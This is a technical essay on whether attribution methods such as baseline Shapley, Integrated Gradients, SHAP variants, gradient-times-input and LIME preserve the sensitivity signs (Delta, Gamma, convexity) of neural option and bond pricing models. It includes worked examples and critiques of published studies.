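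It is hard to say how often pricing networks go wrong on unseen inputs, and their record elsewhere is mixed. *Volatility Surface Reconstruction using Deep Learning under No-Arbitrage Constraints* (2026) fitted neural networks to volatility surfaces, which give the volatility implied by option prices for each strike and maturity. All the networks broke the butterfly condition at 43% to 45% of the interior grid points, mostly by small amounts. A classical formula broke it almost nowhere but fitted the surface much less accurately than the best networks. The S&P 500 network in *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* did far better on convexity, although nothing in its training imposed that condition.

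### When the corners are safe

Chen and Gao advise against using baseline Shapley when it requires prices from outside the training data, as in a financial crisis. This advice is sensible for their network but too broad as a general rule.

Some networks are trained across their whole input domain. In *Beyond Time Induction*, Lara Rangel and Vazquez Mendoza (2026) trained networks to solve the pricing equation of the Heston model without any market data. They drew each input independently and uniformly from its range, so a high index with high volatility was as common in training as any other pair. The training domain is a box that contains every mixed input. The networks can still have wrong signs there, since they found that accurate prices can coexist with local errors in the derivatives, but a tester can look for those errors before computing any attributions.

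If the architecture enforces the sensitivity signs, they also hold at the corners. *Derivative-Informed Operator Learning for Finance* lists several ways to enforce them, including monotone layers and price functions assembled from pieces that are convex in the strike. Baseline Shapley then keeps the signs regardless of the training data, although the size of each attribution still depends on extrapolated prices.

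Another option is a method that evaluates the model only within the region of the data, which Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) propose in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. They warn that earlier variants, which average over the data, depend too heavily on the input distribution and give misleading explanations.

For options, the simplest remedy may be to use the ratio of the index to the strike as a feature and to model the put's price divided by its strike. If the distribution of returns doesn't depend on the price level, this scaled price depends on the index and the strike only through their ratio. With a strike of 1,000, the ratio falls from 1.27 in August to 0.756 in November. The missing combinations of ratio and volatility then correspond to ordinary contracts. A ratio of 0.756 at low volatility is a put with a strike of 1,680 on August 1, and a ratio of 1.27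 at high volatility is a put with a strike of 595 on November 21. *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* keeps puts up to 50% in or out of the money, which includes both, though trading at such strikes can be thin. The scaled price is decreasing and convex in the ratio, just as the put's price is in the index, so the expected signs stay the same.

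## Integrated Gradients: where the signs survive and where they reverse

Integrated Gradients evaluates the model only on the straight line from baseline to explicand, so it avoids the mixed inputs that cause problems for baseline Shapley. But the line changes with the explicand, so in a sweep of the stock price each grid point has its own line, and the attribution curve is no longer an average of fixed price curves. As a result, Integrated Gradients preserves some sensitivity signs but not others, and we can determine which with a little calculus.

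### Signs that survive

Write fᵢ for the model's derivative in feature i, fᵢᵢ for its second derivative and fᵢⱼ for the mixed derivative in features i and j. All the integrals below run from t = 0 to t = 1 and use the derivatives at the point x' + t(x − x'). The attribution is then the feature's move times its average slope:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)·sᵢ, with sᵢ = ∫ fᵢ dt

If the model never decreases in feature i, sᵢ can't be negative, so the attribution has the same sign as the change in the feature. Chen uses this argument to prove that Integrated Gradients satisfies average individual monotonicity.

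Now raise xᵢ a little. The end of the line moves by the full amount, and a point a fraction t of the way along moves by t times that amount. So

∂sᵢ/∂xᵢ = ∫ t·fᵢᵢ dt

The average slope rises with the feature wherever the model is convex in it and falls wherever the model is concave, as the marginal-effect axioms require.

Chen and Gao reach the same result by comparing points at the same fraction t along the lines from the baseline to two explicands. These points differ only in feature i, and a convex model's slope in that feature is at least as large at the point with the higher value. The argument doesn't use second derivatives, so it also covers ReLU networks that are convex in that feature. It works on both sides of the baseline and for both rising and falling prices.

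Kinks cause little trouble for the attributions themselves. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace every ReLU in a network with a smooth Softplus. They prove that as the Softplus gets sharper, the attributions converge to those of the original network, unless the line runs along a kink for part of its length.

The cross-derivative condition survives too. Differentiating the attribution in another feature j gives

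∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)·∫ t·fᵢⱼ dt

which has the sign of the mixed derivative if feature i is above its baseline and the opposite sign if it is below. When the mixed derivative is constant, the integral is half of it, so Integrated Gradients dilutes the response by the same factor as baseline Shapley.

All of this assumes that the points on the line between the baseline and the input are meaningful. Chen and Guo preferred baseline Shapley for text partly because Integrated Gradients requires turning words into numerical vectors, which may not preserve their order from negative to positive. A pricing model has a milder version of this problem if one of its features must be a whole number, such as the number of remaining exercise dates.

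### The slope of the attribution curve

Demand monotonicity concerns the attribution, not the average slope. By the product rule,

∂IGᵢ/∂xᵢ = ∫ fᵢ dt + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)·∫ t·fᵢᵢ dt

The first term is the average slope and has the right sign. The second term combines the curvature with the distance from the baseline and can have either sign. If the second term has the opposite sign to the first and is larger in magnitude, the attribution curve slopes the wrong way. The next table lists the signs of the two terms.

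| Price, in the given feature | First term | Second term, above the baseline | Second term, below the baseline | Side at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call, in the stock price | + | + | − | Below |
| Put, in the stock price | − | + | − | Above |
| Call, in the strike | − | + | − | Above |
| Put, in the strike | + | + | − | Below |
| Bond, in the interest rate | − | + | − | Above |
| Covered call, in the stock price | + | − | + | Above |

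Volatility has no row because Vomma changes sign, so neither side is safe in general.

"At risk" doesn't mean that the sign will be wrong, and a simple bound often rules it out. Suppose that everywhere on the line the slope fᵢ has the right sign and a size of at least m, while the size of fᵢᵢ is at most M. The average of t is one half, so the second term is at most M/2 times the distance from the baseline. The attribution curve must then have the right slope as long as

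|xᵢ − x'ᵢ| ≤ 2m/M

For a ReLU network, M has to come from changes in the slope over a finite step, since the second derivative misses the kinks.

The curvature of the attribution curve is harder to control. Differentiating once more gives

∂²IGᵢ/∂xᵢ² = 2·∫ t·fᵢᵢ dt + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)·∫ t²·fᵢᵢᵢ dt

The last term contains the third derivative of the price, which the signs of Delta and Gamma don't restrict. This is why the call's attribution curve in the earlier example could turn concave above a stock price of 97.0 even though Gamma was positive everywhere. The bond price's third derivative with respect to the rate is always negative, so the last term adds convexity when the rate is below its baseline and reduces it when the rate is above.

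### An increasing, convex price below its baseline

Chen and Gao's theorem on demand monotonicity for increasing, convex prices relies on the feature being at or above its baseline. One step of the proof multiplies the change in the average slope by xᵢ − x'ᵢ and assumes the product is non-negative.

A counterexample shows that the assumption is necessary. Take

f = x₂·exp(x₁)

with baseline (0, 0) and x₂ = 1 in the explicand. The function is increasing and convex in x₁ as long as x₂ is positive. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the attribution

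exp(x₁) − [exp(x₁) − 1]/x₁

The attribution is −0.267 at x₁ = −3 and −0.297 at x₁ = −2, so raising the feature by one unit lowers its attribution even though the function rises from 0.050 to 0.135. The theorem holds above the baseline, where the attribution rises from 1.00 at x₁ = 1 to 4.19 at x₁ = 2.

With x₁ = −rT and x₂ = c, the example function f becomes c·exp(−rT), the price of a zero-coupon bond. A positive interest rate corresponds to a negative x₁.

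### A thirty-year bond

When the baseline rate and principal are both zero, the rate's attribution is c·[exp(−u) − (1 − exp(−u))/u], where u = rT. Chen and Gao use this formula to show that Integrated Gradients can violate demand monotonicity. For small u, the attribution is close to −c·u/2, so it falls as the rate rises, as it should. For large u, it is close to −c/u, so it rises towards zero as the rate increases.

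The turning point is where the derivative in u is zero, so exp(u) = 1 + u + u², whose positive solution is u ≈ 1.79. The curve stops being convex at u ≈ 3.38, where the second derivative is zero and 2·exp(u) = u³ + u² + 2u + 2.

Chen and Gao present the failure as a problem for long-term bonds at very high interest rates, and mention 1980s inflation. This description fits a ten-year bond, where the turn comes at 17.9%. For a thirty-year bond, the turn comes at 6.0%, which is not extreme, and convexity is lost at 11.3%. The table shows a thirty-year bond with a principal of 100.

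| Rate | Price | Integrated Gradients | Its average slope, per point | Baseline Shapley | Either method, baseline principal 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54.9 | −20.3 | −10.2 | −22.6 | −45.1 |
| 4% | 30.1 | −28.1 | −7.0 | −34.9 | −69.9 |
| 6% | 16.5 | −29.8 | −5.0 | −41.7 | −83.5 |
| 8% | 9.1 | −28.8 | −3.6 | −45.5 | −90.9 |
| 10% | 5.0 | −26.7 | −2.7 | −47.5 | −95.0 |
| 12% | 2.7 | −24.3 | −2.0 | −48.6 | −97.3 |

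Integrated Gradients attributes a smaller loss to the rate at 12% than at 4%, although the bond is worth less than a tenth as much at 12% as at 4%. Every attribution is negative and the average slope rises all the way down the column, so a tester who checked only average individual monotonicity and the marginal-effect axiom would find nothing wrong.

Completeness requires the sum of the attributions to change by as much as the price does. When the rate rises from 6% to 8%, the price falls by 7.5, but the principal's attribution falls by 8.5, from 46.4 to 37.9, so the rate's attribution has to rise by 1.0. In general, the slope of a feature's attribution curve has the wrong sign exactly when the other features' attributions together move in the same direction as the price, and by more.

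Sundararajan and Najmi's description of Integrated Gradients helps explain why the principal absorbs so much of the loss from a higher rate. They cut each feature's change into many small slices, treat each slice as a separate feature and calculate Shapley values. As the slices get thinner, each feature's total approaches its Integrated Gradients attribution. For the bond, slices of principal and slices of the rate rise are added in a thoroughly mixed order. If the final rate is higher, each slice of principal is added at a higher rate and contributes less value, so part of the extra loss is attributed to the principal. The later slices of the rate rise also remove little value, because little is left.

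Ordinary baseline Shapley moves each feature from its baseline to its final value in a single step. Once the principal is in place, raising the rate to 8% includes the whole price change up to 6%, plus the change from 6% to 8%. Chen makes the same point, that baseline Shapley extends the old path while Integrated Gradients replaces it with a different one.

The last column shows that the failure disappears when the baseline and the explicand have the same principal, because only the rate then changes. A baseline principal of 80 is enough to move the turning point from a rate of 6% to about 16%. The failure can't happen if the baseline principal is higher than the explicand's, because the principal's attribution is then negative and moves toward zero as the rate rises. The rate's attribution must therefore fall by more than the price does.

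### A put with a higher strike

Ordinary option data can produce the same failure as the artificial baseline of a bond with no principal. One example is a put with one month to expiry, 20% volatility and, for simplicity, a zero interest rate. In the baseline, the stock price and strike are both 100. In the explicand, the strike is 110 and the stock price varies. The attributions below come from the Black–Scholes price.

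| Stock price | Put price | Stock's attribution, Integrated Gradients | Stock's attribution, baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 5.7 | −3.2 | −3.0 |
| 110 | 2.5 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| 115 | 0.8 | −5.1 | −5.8 |
| 120 | 0.2 | −4.5 | −6.1 |
| 130 | 0.0 | −3.6 | −6.2 |
| 140 | 0.0 | −3.1 | −6.2 |

Above a stock price of about 115, Integrated Gradients attributes less and less of the put's loss to the stock. The put has almost no value left to lose there, so the correct curve would be nearly flat. Baseline Shapley levels off near −6.2. The Integrated Gradients curve reverses because a higher final stock price moves the integration path away from the money sooner, and Delta is close to zero along the rest of the path.

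The earlier bound guarantees the sign of the slope at a stock price of 110, but not at 115. At 110, the smallest Delta on the line is 0.49 in absolute value and the largest Gamma is 0.069, so the guarantee holds up to a distance of 2 × 0.49 / 0.069, or about 14 dollars. The actual distance is 10 dollars. At 115, Delta shrinks to 0.21 at the end of the line, which reduces the guaranteed distance to about 6 dollars, while the actual distance grows to 15.

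With the same zero baseline, Integrated Gradients does far worse on the matching put than on the one-year call. The stock price's attribution is −S·N(−d₁), which rises from −62.25 at a stock price of 80 to −6.28 at 130. The put's value falls from 16.98 to 0.56 over the same range, so the attribution curve slopes upward throughout when it should slope downward.

### The 2008 option networks

Chen and Gao also tested both methods on networks trained on their 123,969 option records from 2008. The records came from Wharton Research Data Services, an academic data provider. They used LIBOR, the rate at which large banks lent to each other, as the interest rate.

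They trained one ReLU network for calls and another for puts, each for 1,000 steps of conjugate-gradient optimisation with a penalty on large weights. The root-mean-square errors were 3.73 for calls and 3.85 for puts. They say that these errors are somewhat larger than in calmer periods and that the networks are for demonstration only.

Their first example explains a single call. The baseline is the average call on the first day, and the explicand is a call from February 5, when the market was still fairly calm:

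| Feature | Baseline | Explicand |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 1,433.8 | 1,344.8 |
| Interest rate | 4.26% | 3.09% |
| Time to expiry, in years | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Strike | 1,396 | 1,150 |
| Volatility | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The two methods gave similar results. The index and the strike received the largest attributions, the shorter life had a clearly negative effect, and the interest rate and volatility had little effect. These results are plausible, but they are a weak test of signs because they cover only one explicand.

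Chen and Gao report that in the index sweep from 1,300 to 1,500, both methods kept the increasing marginal effect for a call and the convexity for a put. The theory predicts this if the networks have the right signs. Chen and Gao's axioms cover only explicands above the baseline index of 1,433.8, about a third of the sweep, but the average-slope result also holds below the baseline.

A call's demand monotonicity is at risk in the part of the sweep below 1,433.8. With Black–Scholes in place of the network, the risk is small. At an index of 1,300, the average Delta on the line is about 0.74, and the curvature term subtracts only about 0.10.

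In the last sweep, the index runs from 1,220 to 1,320 for a put with a strike of 1,300, a volatility of 0.40 and a rate of 4.0%. The baseline has an index of 1,250, a strike of 1,240, a volatility of 0.25 and a rate of 4.2%. Both have 0.3 years to expiry. Chen and Gao report that baseline Shapley satisfied demand monotonicity here but Integrated Gradients violated it. They say the violation is due to the put's large Gamma near the money.

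Large Gamma near the money is the right mechanism, as the one-month put shows, but it can't explain this example if the network prices puts roughly as Black–Scholes does. Putting the Black–Scholes price through the same sweep gives the index these attributions:

| Index | Index's attribution |
|---|---|
| 1,220 | 14.8 |
| 1,250 | 0 |
| 1,280 | −13.3 |
| 1,300 | −21.4 |
| 1,320 | −28.8 |

The attribution falls at every step. At 1,320, the average Delta on the line is −0.41 and the curvature term adds back less than 0.06. With that Delta, the curvature term would have to be more than seven times as large for the curve to turn upwards. The bound also rules out a reversal in this range. With Delta at least 0.407 in absolute value and Gamma at most 0.0023, the slope is guaranteed to stay negative up to about 350 index points above the baseline, and the sweep ends 70 points above it.

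So the violation probably comes from the network itself. Its slope can jump at the ReLU kinks, and its Delta may have the wrong sign over part of the range, in which case demand monotonicity wouldn't apply. The explicand is also doubtful, because an index of 1,300 with a volatility of 0.40 looks like the combination of high index and high volatility that Chen and Gao say the 2008 data lack. Integration error could also be the cause, since they don't say how many points they used.

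Checking the put network's Delta along the lines in the sweep would help separate these explanations. If Delta were never positive there, the violation would come from Integrated Gradients, even if the network's curvature were unrealistic. Chen and Gao don't report such a check.

The experiment also can't show how common the failure is. Each plot shows one sweep of one trained network against one baseline. The experiment doesn't count violations over many contracts, measure their size or repeat the test with retrained networks. The bond and the one-month put are better evidence that Integrated Gradients can fail, because the signs of their sensitivities are known. How often it fails on a real options book is unknown, but the bound suggests that this depends mostly on how many contracts are close to expiry and how far apart the baseline and explicand are.

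### Does an average have to follow every step?

Friedman and Moulin's cost-sharing result had predicted the failure 22 years before Integrated Gradients appeared. What remains in dispute is how much it matters.

Chen defends Integrated Gradients by arguing that an attribution is essentially an average, and that demand monotonicity concerns an increase from the current explicand, which is a different baseline. On this view, an average over the whole move need not follow each increment.

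The thirty-year bond's average slope is −5.0 per point at 6% and −3.6 at 8%, because each further rate increase lowers the price by less. But averaging alone can't make the total shrink. If a driver averages 50 km/h over two hours and 40 km/h over three, the distance still grows from 100 to 120 km, because the longer trip includes the shorter one. The bond's total shrinks because the line to 8% doesn't include the line to 6%, where the principal is 100. When the rate on the new line reaches 6%, the principal is only 75.

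Chen's remedy of using the earlier state as the baseline does work here. Start from a rate of 6% and a principal of 100 and raise the rate to 8%. The rate's attribution is −7.5, the full price change, with the right sign. The difficulty comes when someone adds the steps together:

| Route from a zero baseline to a rate of 8% and a principal of 100 | Rate | Principal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one step | −28.8 | 37.9 | 9.1 |
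| First to 6% and 100, then to 8% | −37.3 | 46.4 | 9.1 |

Both rows use Integrated Gradients and both are complete, but they differ by 8.5 in the loss they attribute to the rate. A desk that reports in steps gets the right sign for every step in which the price is monotone in the rate. But its totals depend on where it places the steps, so two desks with the same position at the start and end of the year could report different interest-rate losses.

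The defence is strongest when a report shows one attribution for one move, or when it shows average slopes. A reader who sees −5.0 and −3.6 per point will correctly conclude that the later increases hurt less. The defence is weakest for the earlier stress report, which lists several scenarios against one baseline. Subtracting the 8% figure from the 12% figure suggests that the bondholder gained 4.5 when the interest rate rose from 8% to 12%, but they actually lost 6.3.

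The problem arises only when several features differ from the baseline, as in scenarios that combine a fall in the index with a jump in volatility. A risk manager who wants to keep using Integrated Gradients in those scenarios can calculate the bound for each feature, or run the sweep and look for a turning point before comparing the amounts.

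## SHAP variants, gradient-times-input and LIME

Many recent papers explain pricing networks with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP refers to several calculations that average over feature orders but treat absent features differently. Sundararajan and Najmi trace two of them to Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's 2017 paper, which introduced SHAP. One fills in absent features with values drawn from data and keeps the slope and curvature signs that baseline Shapley keeps. The other averages the price over the absent features' distribution given the present features, and it can reverse those signs.

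### A random baseline

Random-baseline SHAP draws many baselines from a background dataset, computes baseline Shapley values against each one and averages them. The attributions sum to the explicand's price minus the average price over the background. Since a baseline Shapley curve is already an average of shifted price curves, averaging again preserves any slope or curvature sign that all those price curves share.

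When the background contains several contracts, there is no single baseline against which to compare the sign of an attribution. Consider a one-year call with a strike of 100, and two background contracts that differ from it only in having stock prices of 80 and 120. Their call prices are 1.86 and 26.17, which average 14.01. At a stock price of 100, the average of the two background stock prices, the call is worth 10.45, so the stock price's attribution is −3.56. The attribution is positive only above a stock price of about 105.2.

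The attribution is negative even though delta is positive throughout, because the call is convex and the average of its prices therefore exceeds its price at the average stock price. When the price increases with a feature, the attribution is guaranteed to be positive only if the feature is above every background value, and negative only if it is below every one. In between, the sign depends on the shape of the price curve and on the background data, so a tester can't count a negative attribution as a violation.

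The average slope doesn't work here either. Dividing the call's attribution by the stock's distance from the background mean gives +4.2 at a stock price of 99 and −2.9 at 101, but these values are artefacts of dividing by a small number. A tester should check the curve's second differences instead. The cross-difference condition also becomes ambiguous, because baselines above the feature's value have the opposite effect to those below it.

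Random baselines increase the number of unseen inputs. With five features, a background of 100 records can produce 3,000 mixtures of the explicand with a background record, many of which will pair one day's index with another day's volatility.

### Conditional SHAP can reverse Delta

Conditional SHAP addresses that problem. For each set of present features, it averages the model's price over cases where those features have their explicand values. If the index is present and volatility is absent, it averages over the volatilities that normally occur with that index level.

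A linear price shows what this does to the signs. Let f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. Given only x₁, the expected value of x₂ is ρx₁, and the reverse holds for x₂. The four average prices are therefore

v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = (b₁ + ρb₂)·x₁, v({2}) = (b₂ + ρb₁)·x₂, v({1,2}) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

and averaging the two orders gives

A₁ = (b₁ + ρb₂/2)·x₁ − (ρb₁/2)·x₂

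The slope of feature 1's attribution is b₁ + b₂ρ/2. With b₁ = 1, b₂ = 3 and ρ = −0.8, it is −0.2, although the price rises by 1 for each unit increase in x₁. Random-baseline SHAP gives a slope of 1 on the same data.

The example x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 shows where the negative sign comes from. If x₁ comes first, its high value suggests a low x₂, so the expected price falls from 0 to −1.4. Learning that x₂ is average then adds 2.4. If x₂ comes first, it adds nothing and x₁ adds 1. The averages are −0.2 for x₁ and +1.2 for x₂, so x₂ gets the larger attribution even though it is at its mean.

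Stock price and volatility have the correlation needed for this reversal. *Shapley-Based Structural Analysis of Neural Calibration for Stochastic Volatility Models* (Afzali, Della Corte and Papapantoleon, 2026) uses correlations of −0.95 to −0.10 in the Heston model and −0.71 to −0.59 in a "rough" variant, the latter range based on S&P 500 data. In the linear example the sign flips at −0.67, inside the second range. However, these are correlations between the random shocks to the price and the variance, while conditional SHAP depends on how the two features vary together in the dataset, which can be quite different.

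The next table applies the formula to one-year options with the stock at 100, 20% volatility and a 5% rate. It replaces each option price with its linear approximation and assumes standard deviations of 5 dollars for the stock and 7 percentage points for volatility, with a correlation of −0.8.

| Option | Delta | Slope of the stock's attribution | Vega, per point | Slope of volatility's attribution |
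|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call, strike 70 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.04 | −0.24 |
| Call, strike 100 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Call, strike 150 | 0.047 | −0.008 | 0.098 | 0.084 |
| Put, strike 100 | −0.36 | −0.57 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Conditional SHAP reverses the sign of Delta for a call far out of the money, where volatility matters more than the stock price, and the sign of Vega for a call far in the money, where the stock price matters more. Near the money, it preserves both signs but shrinks the call's slopes. It also preserves both signs for a put, because a falling stock price and rising volatility both raise the put's price, but it exaggerates both effects.

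The sign of gamma can also reverse. The function f = ¼x₁² + x₁x₂ is convex in x₁, with a second derivative of 0.5. With standard normal features, the second derivative of x₁'s attribution is 0.5 + ρ, or −0.3 at the same correlation. The ρ term comes from the mixed derivative, which is vanna when the features are stock price and volatility.

Staying near the data does not make up for this in a sign test. In the 2008 example, conditional SHAP avoids the unseen pairing of an index of 1,270 with a volatility of 0.81 by using the average price on days when the index was near 1,270, which can be estimated from the data. That average includes the effect of the calm markets that usually accompany a high index. For a call far out of the money, a high index can therefore mean a lower price on average. This is useful to someone who forecasts option prices from the index alone, but not to a trader who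 hedges the call, because buying shares does not hedge volatility. The conditional attribution correctly describes the joint behaviour of the market, but a sign test measures the effect of moving one input while the others stay fixed.

Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two variants coincide when the features are independent, so conditional SHAP then keeps the slope and curvature signs too. But with independent features the mixed inputs are not unusual, so conditional SHAP is not needed to avoid them.

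### Ignored features and unique values

Conditional SHAP can also give a non-zero attribution to a feature the model ignores. Setting b₁ = 0 in the linear example leaves A₁ = ρb₂x₁/2, which is −1.2 at x₁ = 1. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same failure in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data for 442 patients. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero attributions to those seven, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

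Their second finding is that conditional SHAP can give every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does, when the data are sparse. Applied directly to the training records, it averages the price over the records that match the explicand in the present features. If every feature value of the explicand is unique, any one feature singles out the explicand's own record. The first feature in each order then receives the whole difference from the average price, and the others receive nothing. Each feature comes first in equally many orders, so their average attributions are equal.

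This partly applies to option data, because contracts quoted at the same time share an index level and a VIX value. If each of those values occurs on only one day, either one identifies the day, so the method gives them equal attributions. For a call on November 21, 2008, the fall in the index should get a negative attribution and the rise in volatility a positive one, so equal attributions get at least one sign wrong.

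Sundararajan and Najmi tried smoothing, which averages over records within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the record being explained instead of requiring an exact match. This reduces the problem, but the attributions change with the width of that range, and the method doesn't determine which width is right.

They also give a small example in which demand monotonicity fails. The model is 100x + y, and the data consist of three equally likely records, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With x = 1, raising y from 0 to 1 lowers y's attribution from 16.1 to −7.9, because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1 in these data. They saw no significant failures of this kind in the diabetes study.

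One of their criticisms, that conditional SHAP violates linearity, is mistaken. Their example explains y² as a function of y alone, x as a function of x alone, and the sum as a function of both. When all three are treated as functions of both features, y's attribution is 11.25 for y², 2 for x and 13.25 for the sum. A risk manager can therefore add up conditional attributions across a portfolio, as long as every contract uses the same features and data.

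### The gradient, alone and times the input

The plain gradient is the list of the fitted model's first derivatives, so it is the most direct way for a tester to get the sign of Delta. As an attribution, it is flawed because its entries don't sum to the price difference and don't change sign when a feature moves from above its baseline to below it.

Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value gives gradient-times-input, which amounts to a desk's sensitivity-times-move estimate with a baseline of zero. For the bond as a function of the rate alone, with u = rT, the result is

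r·(−T·c·exp(−rT)) = −c·u·exp(−u)

The derivative in u is −c·(1 − u)·exp(−u), which changes sign at u = 1. The attribution therefore starts to shrink at a rate of 10% for a ten-year bond and 3.3% for a thirty-year bond. With a principal of 100 and a maturity of thirty years:

| Rate | Price change from a zero rate | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −45.1 | −32.9 |
| 4% | −69.9 | −36.1 |
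| 6% | −83.5 | −29.8 |
| 8% | −90.9 | −21.8 |
| 10% | −95.0 | −14.9 |

Integrated Gradients fails on this bond only when the principal also changes, but gradient-times-input fails even with a single feature, where completeness alone would guarantee the right answer. It uses the slope at the end of the move, which is the flattest along the way when the price is convex and falling.

Every number in the last column has the right sign, though. Dividing each one by the rate gives the gradient, which rises with the rate as convexity requires. The method therefore passes the sign and average-slope tests but fails demand monotonicity. It also passes the cross-difference test, because differentiating (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)·fᵢ with respect to another feature xⱼ gives (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)·fᵢⱼ.

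For a Black–Scholes call, the gradient-times-input attributions of the stock price and strike sum to the call price, and they equal those from Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline for both features.

The sign of a gradient-times-input attribution depends on where the input's zero point lies. If the network takes log-moneyness as its input, the feature is negative whenever the stock is below the strike, so a call's positive derivative becomes a negative attribution. If the developer has standardised the inputs, zero means the training average. A tester should subtract an explicit baseline value from the input before multiplying by the gradient.

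### What LIME's straight line preserves

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a weighted linear regression around the input being explained and uses the coefficients as the explanation. To get data for the regression, it perturbs the input many times and records the network's output each time. It gives more weight to perturbed inputs closer to the original.

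With one feature, the least-squares coefficient has a convenient form. Write x_a and x_b for two perturbed inputs, f_a and f_b for their prices, and w_a and w_b for their weights. Then

β = Σ w_a·w_b·(x_a − x_b)·(f_a − f_b) / Σ w_a·w_b·(x_a − x_b)²

where both sums run over all pairs. This is an average of the slopes (f_a − f_b)/(x_a − x_b) between pairs of points, with weights that are never negative. If the price never decreases, no slope is negative and neither is β. If the price is convex and the whole cloud of points shifts upwards with the explicand, every one of those slopes rises or stays the same, and so does β. The coefficient therefore behaves like a smoothed Delta, and the way it changes with the stock price has the sign of Gamma.

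The smoothing also reveals the curvature at ReLU kinks, which automatic differentiation misses. For max(0, S − 100), LIME with normally distributed perturbations that have a standard deviation of 10 dollars gives coefficients of about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.84 at stock prices of 90, 100 and 110.

With several features, the argument needs a large sample and weighted perturbations that are roughly normal. By Stein's lemma, each coefficient then equals the average of the model's derivative over those perturbations, even if they are correlated. In the linear example with ρ = −0.8, LIME returns 1 and 3, so it can sample near the data without reversing the sign of Delta.

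That protection disappears if the software drops features to shorten the explanation. When the perturbations are correlated and the regression omits x₂, the coefficient of x₁ is b₁ + ρb₂ = −1.4. As with sampled Shapley values, the tester should reuse the same random draws at every grid point.

LIME's explanations can be less local than its name suggests. With binning switched off, the lime package by default draws its samples around the training average, then weights them by distance from the explicand. With five features and the default kernel width, the centre of the weighted samples is only about a quarter of the way from the training average to the explicand. Sweeping the index over 200 points therefore moves the centre by only about 52 points. LIME preserves a sensitivity's sign if that sign is the same everywhere in the model, but the sweep can't show where a sign changes.

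Binning changes the meaning of the coefficient altogether. The package's default setting divides each numerical feature into quartiles and replaces its value with a yes-or-no variable for whether a sample falls in the explicand's quartile. The coefficient is then roughly the average price inside the bin minus the average price outside it. Suppose four equally likely bins have average stock prices of 90, 100, 110 and 120, and take the call prices at those points:

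| Bin | Call price | Binned coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5.09 | −13.00 |
| 100 | 10.45 | −5.86 |
| 110 | 17.66 | 3.76 |
| 120 | 26.17 | 15.10 |

When a price always rises, half of binned LIME's coefficients are negative, but they still increase from bin to bin, so a coarse sweep passes the demand monotonicity test. On a one-dollar grid, the curve is a staircase, and each jump produces a positive second difference followed by a negative one of the same size. Binned LIME therefore fails a convexity test for any price that changes between bins. Anyone who wants to test signs with LIME should turn the binning off.

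### What recent papers read off SHAP

Recent papers on options use SHAP for several purposes, and in some of them the signs have nothing to do with Greeks. *Deep g-Pricing for CSI 300 Index Options with Volatility Trajectories* (2026), a study of Chinese index options, uses Shapley values to divide a reduction in pricing error between two sources of information, past volatility and market sentiment. Together they reduce the error for at-the-money puts by 1.474 yuan. A positive value means a more accurate price rather than a higher one. The paper analyses sensitivity separately, using Integrated Gradients.

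Calibration networks solve the inverse of the pricing problem, taking a surface of implied volatilities and returning the parameters of a model such as Heston's. *Uncertainty and Explainability in Deep Rough Volatility* (Brigo, Huser and Leonte, 2026) applies SHAP to the amount of information that a surface provides about each parameter, so a positive value means less uncertainty about that parameter. Afzali and colleagues explain the parameter estimates, but they average the absolute values of the attributions, which removes the signs. Each of their inputs also mixes many points on the surface, and they warn against reading the attribution maps point by point.

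Afzali and colleagues do report their SHAP variant properly. They replace missing features with values from 100 background surfaces, which makes it random-baseline SHAP, and they acknowledge that the recombined inputs may not be admissible volatility surfaces. In *Interpretability in deep learning for finance*, an AlphaGalileo press release about a study of Heston calibration, co-author Xiaoshan Huang goes further and recommends using Shapley values to find network architectures that "reflect the true financial structure of the problem". Choosing a network this way is risky unless the variant used is known to preserve that structure.

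*Learning to Hedge Swaptions* (2025) uses SHAP to read the direction in which each feature moves the hedge positions chosen by networks trained with reinforcement learning. A swaption is an option to enter an interest-rate swap. The paper reports that each feature moves the positions in the same overall direction under two of the training objectives, but agreement between two networks doesn't show that the direction is right. A hedge position plays the role of Delta, so the expected sign of its response to the level of interest rates comes from Gamma, whereas for a price it would come from Delta.

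The clearest attempt to read price sensitivities from SHAP is in *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices*, which includes summary plots for networks that price S&P 500 puts. The plots use 10,000 randomly chosen options from each test period. Each dot is one option, placed horizontally by the feature's SHAP value and usually coloured from blue for low feature values to red for high ones. Red dots appear on the positive side for strike and time to maturity, so the paper concludes that the price rises with both, as theory suggests.

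For random-baseline SHAP, this is a reasonable first check. If the network's price rises with the strike, raising one option's strike can't lower its SHAP value. But the dots belong to different options, with different index levels, maturities and volatilities, so the plot is not a sweep. It can also hide a good many violations, such as the 17% of cases in which the paper's direct tests found that the price failed to rise steadily with maturity. (For puts far in the money, theory doesn't even guarantee that direction.)

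The paper's interpretation of the index is harder to accept. It describes the index's SHAP values as mostly negative, with blue points, and concludes that a lower index raises the price of a put. In the usual colouring, blue points with negative SHAP values would mean the opposite, that a low index lowers the predicted price. The network may well have the correct sign, and the paper may just describe the plot badly. The paper's direct tests don't settle this because they vary only the strike and the maturity.

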